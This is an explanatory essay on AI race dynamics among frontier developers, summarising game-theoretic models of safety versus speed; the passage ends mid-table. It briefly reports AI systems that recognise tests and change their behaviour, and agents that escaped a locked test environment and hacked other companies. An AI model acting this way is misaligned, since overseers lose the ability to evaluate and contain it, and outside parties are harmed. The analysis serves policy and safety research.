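# Whether developers of advanced AI can be expected to act for the common good under competitive pressure

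## The question, and how to judge a developer's restraint

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Being first brings customers, investment and sought-after staff, and it may also give a government military strength. But if a developer moves too fast, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. The question is whether developers can be expected to hold back for the common good, which here means the good of everyone AI affects, including people with no stake in the developer.

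By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Competitive pressure is the loss of money, staff, influence or security that an actor expects if it slows down and its rivals do not.

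### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that developers will hold back may mean that developers are selfish, caring about their own profit, power, status or survival and little about anyone else. They may also mean that competition makes even well-meaning developers act as if they were selfish, because the careful ones fall behind and lose influence over what happens next. A third position is that people who design laws and institutions should assume selfishness whether or not it is real, as David Hume recommended for anyone who holds power. This advice is often mistaken for a description of how people behave.

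Different evidence bears on each. Showing that developers are selfish requires evidence about their motives. If the claim about competition is right, the same people will take more care when the pressure lifts, which an experimenter could test by varying the pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers less direct evidence. Its participants raced in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. The maximum risk from unsafe choices differed between groups, but the competitive structure stayed the same. The study traces unsafe development partly to the opponent's behaviour and to fear of falling behind, and not to risk preferences alone. That fits the claim about competition, but it does not show how the same people would behave without a rival. The advice to planners could be sound even if every developer alive today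 were honest, because the rules can also apply to later developers.

Conflating the claims can do harm. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treat companies as if they were motivated only by profit, in order to study a kind of worst case. They do not find this picture plausible, since companies consist of people who care how their products affect others, and they warn that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". For example, a lab that assumes its rivals are selfish has no reason to wait for them.

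### Two labs and a delayed release

Suppose two labs each have a new model ready. Each can release it now or spend three more months looking for dangerous faults, such as an ability to help criminals break into hospital computers. The delay would reduce sales. If a lab skips the search and its model has such a fault, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the damage, though they may never have bought anything from either lab. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people other than those who chose the action. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. Lawsuits only partly correct the problem, because a very large disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

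Now suppose A delays and B does not. B takes A's customers and also shares in whatever A's caution produces, such as better test methods or greater public trust in AI. B is free riding, because it benefits from A's restraint without contributing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity distinguishes contributing by giving something to a common pool from contributing by holding back, as when factories limit pollution. Delaying a release is the second kind. Cullity also points out that a free rider problem can exist without any free riders. If both labs release at once, neither benefits from the other's restraint, but the same incentive led both to release. The philosopher Tim Juvshik applied the idea to AI in 2023, when an open letter asked labs to pause training the strongest models for six months. Firms that ignored the letter stood to gain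 both a lead and a safer field, and Juvshik concluded that only enforceable rules would work.

Some dangers would harm the labs too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a common disaster, which would end the profits of both. Its likelihood depends on how far the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety. This is a shared hazard, a risk that any one developer can create and that all would suffer. It gives each lab a selfish reason for care, which a pure externality does not. But the reward for being careful alone is small, because one lab's delay cannot protect it from another lab's model.

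The three months would go mostly to testing, which has become harder. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A lab in a hurry tests less and releases earlier, so the public encounters the faults first. It may also skimp on security. In July 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Faults can also pass from one system to the next. By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, so a fault that nobody has understood can end up in the next model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that building without regard for safety is faster, so a race draws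 time and money away from safety research. Racing does not automatically make developers less careful, however, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all push the other way, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes.

### Changing one number

A small table can show the labs' choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

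| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases now** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by delaying and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by delaying and 2 by releasing. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 2 each, though both would have got 4 by delaying. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (here 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (4), the punishment for mutual defection (2), and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0).

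The temptation could fall from 5 to 3 while everything else stays the same. Customers may have grown wary of untested models, or the lab's managers may have come to fear what their own model might do.

| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases now** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to delay if B delays, but still does best to release if B releases. The table therefore has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which neither lab would gain by changing its choice alone, and both labs prefer the one where both delay. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

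A's best choice now depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B delaying. Delaying is worth 4*p* to A and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so delaying is better only if *p* is greater than two thirds. At even odds A releases, although A and B would both much prefer that both waited. With the payoffs in the first table, delaying would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability.

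So trust alone cannot get the labs out of the prisoner's dilemma. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by fining hasty release. A fine of more than 1 removes the gain from rushing when the rival waits, and a fine of more than 2 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, a lab that believes its rival will wait prefers to wait too, so each lab needs evidence that the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race between states to build superintelligence, distinguishes binding commitments, which change the payoffs, from verification, which leaves the payoffs alone but gives each side confidence in the other. The two sides don't need to be certain, and the worse the race is for both compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence they need.

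Researchers disagree about which table describes the real world, and the answer depends mainly on how much danger a leading developer sees in its own success. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone always loses. The formula leaves out disasters that strike the winner, which are the whole basis of the opposing case. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state that won the race would risk war, loss of control over its own system and a seizure of power at home, so neither side would want to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to.

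Even a developer that sees the danger of advanced AI may build it. *The Manhattan Trap* gives the example of a government that puts the chance of losing control of its own system at 10 per cent, but thinks that if it abstains there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will build one. If the government thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will build the system.

### Five conditions for cooperation

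Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, described the problem early, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps its spending on safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, even if it competes over everything else. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the four payoffs, and the fifth is trust. The right-hand column applies each condition to the assurance game above.

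| Condition | What it means for the two labs | Change in the second table |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks it likely that the other will delay | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both delay | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Delaying alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | Releasing alone gains less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both release | 2 becomes 1 |

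Any one of the four changes in payoff lowers the trust that A needs from two thirds to one half. Trust and payoffs also affect each other, since a lab that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to expect restraint from that rival. But if one lab visibly loses trust in the other, that encourages the other to lose trust in return. The problem is worse when the labs are nearly level, because a small saving of time can then decide who leads.

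The scheme helps to explain why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not usually race to the bottom, each lowering its standards for fear of losing to the others. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market have penalised drug companies for their failures. These forces are weaker for AI companies, because buyers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a model is, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review that de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, which considers government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the people involved, and finds none of them sufficient alone.

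The 2019 paper contains no data on how AI companies behave, and its authors call it the beginning of a research programme. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that it may bring none. They also give each company two clearly distinct options, though a real company may cut corners without noticing or disagree with its rival about whether it has kept an agreement. But they suspect that a one-off game makes the outlook too pessimistic, since companies that interact repeatedly can build trust and punish cheating.

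### Four tests of restraint

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, a passage that the law and policy site Lawfare singled out. Those are the preferences of a lab in the assurance game. But a lab in the prisoner's dilemma could also benefit from writing the same sentence, because a rival's delay helps a lab in either game. To learn more, one has to look at conduct and ask whether an act of restraint required a sacrifice, whether it was voluntary, whether the developer kept to it when rivals did not match it, and whether outsiders could check it.

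Giving up revenue, staff or a competitive lead is better evidence of a developer's restraint than a promise, because it is harder to fake. Leading AI companies began signing voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and signing required little of them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they then did, and credited only five with reporting safety evaluations.

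When a regulator orders a delay, the delay is evidence about the regulator rather than the developer's restraint. Public anger can have much the same effect as an order, and companies sometimes act early to avoid a law. Askell and colleagues note that other industries have regulated themselves for that reason. Few acts are wholly voluntary, so it is useful to ask what the developer would have suffered had it refused.

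Developers' promises also have to hold up under competition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a central safety pledge. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the website Frontier Voices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which labs revise their commitments on their own authority, and when one weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following. But a broken promise doesn't necessarily show that a lab was insincere, because in the assurance game even a fully sincere lab releases once it expects its rival to. A developer that made real sacrifices for a while and then gave way looks more like a well-meaning actor under pressure than a selfish one, even if the public ends up no safer.

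Without outside checks, nobody can establish whether a developer is exercising restraint. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that labs define safety, assess themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Secrecy limits what the public knows and also weakens restraint among rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when each can temporarily hide its latest capabilities.

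A developer could pass all four tests and still be acting in its own interest. Caution can protect its reputation, prevent lawsuits or keep its own staff alive. A call for everyone to slow down may benefit whoever is ahead, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Such restraint also protects bystanders, but only while it benefits the developer.

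## A model of teams racing to build AI first

A real lab can choose how long to test and how much to spend on security, not just whether to release at once or wait three months. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree and calculates how much of it a team gives up when others are trying to finish first. The paper appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models keep its basic structure and change one or two assumptions.

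### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that AI matters. It works with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

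Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A team that drops every precaution gains only one point, so a larger µ makes capability matter more compared with risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, one point seldom changes the winner. If they range from 0 to 0.5, any team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

The paper then looks for the safety levels that form an equilibrium. It suggests that real teams might reach these levels gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

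### How much safety the leader can afford

If two teams know each other's capability and the stronger team leads by *d*, it can be safer than the weaker team by up to *d* and still win, because each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit.

Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can accept defeat, and then the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. Or it can win, by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is worth just under *s* − *d*. It accepts defeat as long as

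(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have, because a winner's expected payoff is its own chance of success. So it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The runner-up's safety is *s* − *d*. If the runner-up took more care than that, the leader would too, and the runner-up would then do better by undercutting the leader.

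With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The leader cannot do better by choosing 0.6, because the runner-up would then cut its own safety to win, for a payoff of almost 0.4 rather than the 0.36 it would get by losing. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A lead as large as the enmity allows total safety. With no lead, even slight enmity results in both teams taking no precautions.

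At an enmity of 0.4, this outcome gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3. Both would get twice as much, 1 and 0.6, if the runner-up could bind itself not to undercut the leader, who would then choose total safety. Without a binding promise, the runner-up would be tempted to cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win. The loss comes from the same temptation as in the prisoner's dilemma, although here the stronger team still wins the race.

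### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider a version in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. This lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, since all the teams have the same chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1.

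In another version, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Its equilibrium safety level is then *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so more capable teams take more care. The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give for a few cases.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
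| 2 teams, µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lower when skill matters more in deciding who wins and when there is less enmity between teams. Surprisingly, it is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' skill. A team without this information has to average over every rival it might face, and against most of them a small cut in safety would not change who wins. When both teams know that one is just ahead, both also know how large a cut would let the other win.

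Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge when skill matters a great deal, but not in every case. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. As µ, the weight on skill, grows, the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, where *n* is the number of teams. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close finishes, and the chance of those falls only in proportion to 1/µ. In the fourth row of the table, where skill has less weight and there is less enmity, private knowledge is more dangerous.

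*Racing to the precipice* calls this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. The paper is cautious about recommending secrecy, since secrecy can also hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. In 2013 it judged AI research to be close to the model's no-information version, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats that version as a lower limit on what competitors know, since in practice they are likely to have some idea of how to build the technology.

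### More competitors

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always raises the risk of disaster when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, or know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster under their formula is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

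*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" (the paper's term) but delays AGI's arrival. The central result is that if the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

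They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each firm, yet the firms race anyway. Below that level, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a June article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda attributes the racing to the shared hazard, since a firm that stays out still bears the risk but has no chance of the prize. This differs from a race in which each firm is confident that it will succeed, and it would explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions to go faster.

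Extra money or computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but it has opposite effects on the danger above and below the same critical number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources may make AGI safer, since a firm then has enough for both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a small industry. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for them, and the authors also see merit in a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to slow down.

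None of this requires firms to care about anyone else. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to match rivals. The authors also expect that if one firm could convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors would slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about that. In Gan's model, a lab's restraint changes its rivals' odds of winning the commercial prize. If the restraint is slight, rivals slow down only when the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps. When the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan also gives each new lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. An illustrative calculation covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that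 surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 11 per cent of its computing power into making models more capable when there are two labs, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent when there are four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four.

These figures depend on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't grow with the number of labs. If each lab adds a danger of its own, labs may respond to new entrants by slowing down. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs. So the claim that more competitors mean more danger depends less on this assumption than the claim that each competitor becomes more reckless.

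### Short races and long ones

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, and nobody can reward or punish a rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which players can react to each other. Simulated players meet in pairs, and over time they tend to copy those who do better. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first player to finish all the rounds wins a large prize. Following safety rules reduces a player's gain in every round. Players who ignore the rules move faster, by a factor of *v*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

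Some players are always safe, some are never safe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

In a short race the final prize outweighs everything else. Two players share it whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but unsafe players reach it *v* times as fast and lose their winnings with probability *p*. The players are therefore better off if all are safe when *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which is the same as *p* being greater than 1 − 1/*v*. If unsafe players move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the risk must be above 33 per cent.

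But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against one opponent of each kind, an unsafe player wins one and a half prizes in total, three times as much as a safe player. Safe play therefore spreads only if 3*v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which here means a risk above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. This range grows with the number of competitors. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, derives a formula for larger groups. With five teams, the formula raises the upper limit from 78 to 94 per cent.

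Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because one careful round is enough to lose the lead and the prize. In a very long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize. A conditionally safe player loses a little in the first round and then matches its opponent, so recklessness brings no lasting advantage. Suppose each round is worth 4, safety subtracts 1 from a player's payoff and nobody monitors the players. By the earlier paper's formulas, conditional safety then has the advantage over recklessness once the risk exceeds 25 per cent, while unconditional safety needs a risk of about 64 per cent. If monitoring is good, unconditional safety does better than conditional safety.

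Beliefs about how long the race will last could therefore affect how safely teams build AI. Han and colleagues warn that advertising AGI as imminent may speed up the race and reduce precautions.

Regulation could sometimes lower social welfare in this model. In a short race with a risk below 33 per cent, the players do better if all of them ignore safety, and in some long races they are also more careful than is best for them. But welfare here means the players' average payoff. The analysis also covers setbacks that spread from one racer to another, but people outside the race have no payoff.

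### Which results depend on the assumptions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a better performance only improves a team's odds. When capabilities are made public in their model, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and teams that discover they are close compete harder. Public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race. The warning against openness is therefore much weaker when the race is uncertain. It also assumes that teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that when firms can watch each other over time, seeing a rival stop can give a firm reason to stop too.

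If the runner-up might win by luck, the leader can no longer count on a safety of *d*/*e*. If a losing team's AI can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each team can leave some of the precautions to the other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a wider gap between the two states raises the risk when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary.

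The amount of danger also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. Gan assumes a commercial prize that an early lab is more likely to win but may still lose. With three labs racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure from a scenario, not an estimate. If a head start counts for half as much, the chance falls to 49 per cent. If the prize goes to a lab at random, it falls to 12 per cent, which is still above the 6 per cent under a common rule because of the externality between labs.

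Gan also considers labs that publish every finding immediately, so all work from the same frontier. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears the full danger that its research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, *Racing to the Precipice* warns only about telling rivals how far one has got, which is different from giving them the research itself.

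Safety may also slow teams less than the original model assumes. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only *k* units, the same derivation gives the leader a safety of *d*/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 and *k* at one half, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If *k* is zero, or if customers prefer reliable systems so strongly that safety helps a team win, every team chooses total safety. The number of teams, their enmity and what they know about each other then make no difference, so all of the paper's main results depend on how much safety lowers a team's score.

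In Gan's model, however, racing labs offset some of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. A 25 per cent improvement in what labs learn from safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if their speed stayed the same. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team knows the true risk and regards a disaster as the worst outcome. If both teams instead saw only four fifths of the danger, a real risk of 50 per cent would look like 40 per cent. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25, the same drop as when enmity doubled. A lead equal to the enmity would no longer bring total safety either. In the original model a lone team always chooses total safety, but a team that saw no danger would have no reason for precautions even without rivals,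 so removing the competition would not help.

Motives enter the model only through enmity, a misleading term because it does not necessarily measure ill will. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first brings no great advantage, or because a disaster would damage an economy it depends on. Conversely, a company that would go bankrupt if it either lost the race or caused a disaster has an enmity of 1, even if it wishes its rivals well.

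Indifference to outsiders works in the same way. If a firm values winning at 100, a rival's success at 60 and a disaster at 0, its enmity is 0.4. If most of the harm would fall on other people, an indifferent firm might value a disaster at 40 instead. A rival's success is then only a third of the way from disaster to victory, and enmity rises to about 0.67. With two such firms and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety drops from 0.5 to 0.3, even though nothing about the competition has changed.

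But distrust among unselfish teams can reduce safety just as much. Suppose two teams don't mind who wins, but each believes the other's precautions are only 60 per cent as effective as they should be. If the rival wins with a safety of *s*, each expects a good outcome with probability 0.6*s*. A team with an enmity of 0.4 that fully trusts its rival has the same payoff, so the leader again chooses a safety of 0.5. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to AGI, a state's belief that it is better at safety likewise serves to justify going faster. A low level of safety is therefore poor evidence that a team is selfish, and putting public-spirited people in charge of every lab would not end the race unless they also trusted one another's work.

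## When self-interested firms would slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). Two papers from the autumn of 2026 work out how much restraint a purely selfish fear of disaster can produce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that watch each other and can change pace at any time. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models labs that each set their pace once, and calculates how much each motive adds to a lab's speed.

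### A leader that waits

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that depends on how far above the threshold that firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

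Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, so a firm's only reason to slow down is to avoid the disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh then describe a pair of strategies they call the pacing profile. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. This adds no risk, because risk depends only on the leader's distance from the threshold. The leader chooses its best response to a racing follower. If it is on the threshold and waiting is worthwhile, it advances at the same speed as the threshold and lets the follower draw level. If it is a little above, it stops until either safety or the follower catches up, though it sometimes gains by racing slightly further first. If it is far above, it never stops, because it would lose too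 much by waiting for safety.

Tied firms behave similarly. If they are below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance at the pace it does. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up, but beyond a certain distance both race forever. The pacing profile therefore leads to safety only if the firms have not already passed that distance.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half. The leader starts on the threshold, at 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed while the follower races, so both firms and the threshold meet at 0.30 after 0.2 units of time. From then on both firms move at half speed, without risk. If the leader had raced instead, it would have reached 0.40 by then, and the chance that disaster had struck would be 6 per cent, rising to 80 per cent by time 1.

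A leader that slows down gives up its lead in exchange for safety, which makes sense only if the follower also slows down once it catches up. If the follower will race regardless, the leader gets 0.340 times its current profit by waiting for the follower and then racing, and 0.345 times by racing at once. So it races, although two tied firms that both went slowly forever would each get 0.40 times the leader's current profit.

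### When pacing is stable

The result depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing exactly as bad as the actual, changing hazard does. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. When the effective hazard is lower than that, both firms prefer the race, and they do not pace forever in any equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. An agreement between the firms would not help, because neither wants one. Such a hazard is low only compared with the growth in profits, and even a small constant hazard makes disaster certain eventually if the race never stops.

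Against a rival that always races, a firm that slows down gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 1 in the example. When the hazard is higher than that, the pacing profile is still an equilibrium but endless racing is not, because a leader on the threshold would gain from pacing for a while even if its rival kept racing. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the assurance game.

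Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some parameter values, both firms would earn more by taking turns pulling ahead of the threshold than by pacing.

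The finding that greater danger produces restraint conflicts with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the size of the disaster does not deter racers. Every racer in that model bears the same loss whoever causes the disaster, so the loss cancels out when a racer decides whether to move. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the loss does affect the decision, because a leader that waits makes the disaster less likely. The models differ on whether one developer's restraint lowers the danger or only changes who causes it.

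### What a rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows exactly how advanced the other is. But labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a firm's newest capabilities become visible. A firm that abandons the slowdown can then race for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and it keeps the lead it has built.

In the range where both equilibria exist, a lag in seeing rivals' progress can make pacing unstable. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers unchanged, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum drops to about 0.09, so firms facing a lower hazard need to see each other's progress much sooner. When the effective hazard is above the upper limit, pacing is stable however long the lag.

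Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner placed inside a company with access like an employee's, could shorten the lag. They name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. Their model assumes that a hidden system poses no risk until the firm deploys it. This assumption is optimistic, since OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment.

Being able to see whether rivals have stopped can also do harm when firms doubt that those rivals ever would. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and allows for rivals that will never stop. If news of a stop arrives quickly, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it learns that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. The two can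 still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. They no longer can if news is faster than that, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, though a large one would help.

### Three sources of haste

Gan first considers what labs would gain if they all finished a month later. Safety research would have another month to protect the later and more dangerous models, but the existing models would be in use for a month longer. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. At the racing pace the total is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. One more month lowers the total by 0.083 and the chance to about 73 per cent. Gan calls the reduction in the total the value of a month and gives it as 8.3 per cent.

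A lab accepts the extra month only if its value reaches a certain hurdle, which for three racing labs is also 8.3 per cent. It has three parts:

- **Impatience: 0.25.** Waiting postpones the lab's earnings. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a month costs 0.25 per cent. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, they would have no other reason to hurry.
- **Ignored harm to the other labs: 0.50.** When one of three labs slows down, all three become safer, but it counts only its own benefit. It therefore asks for three times as much safety in return, which raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75.
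- **The contest for the prize: 7.5.** A month's delay also lowers a lab's chance of commercial leadership, which costs it 2.5 per cent of its expected payoff. The lab again counts only a third of the benefit of waiting, so this adds 7.5.

A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. The table gives the results of Gan's formulas when one or both of the last two parts are absent.

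| Situation | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
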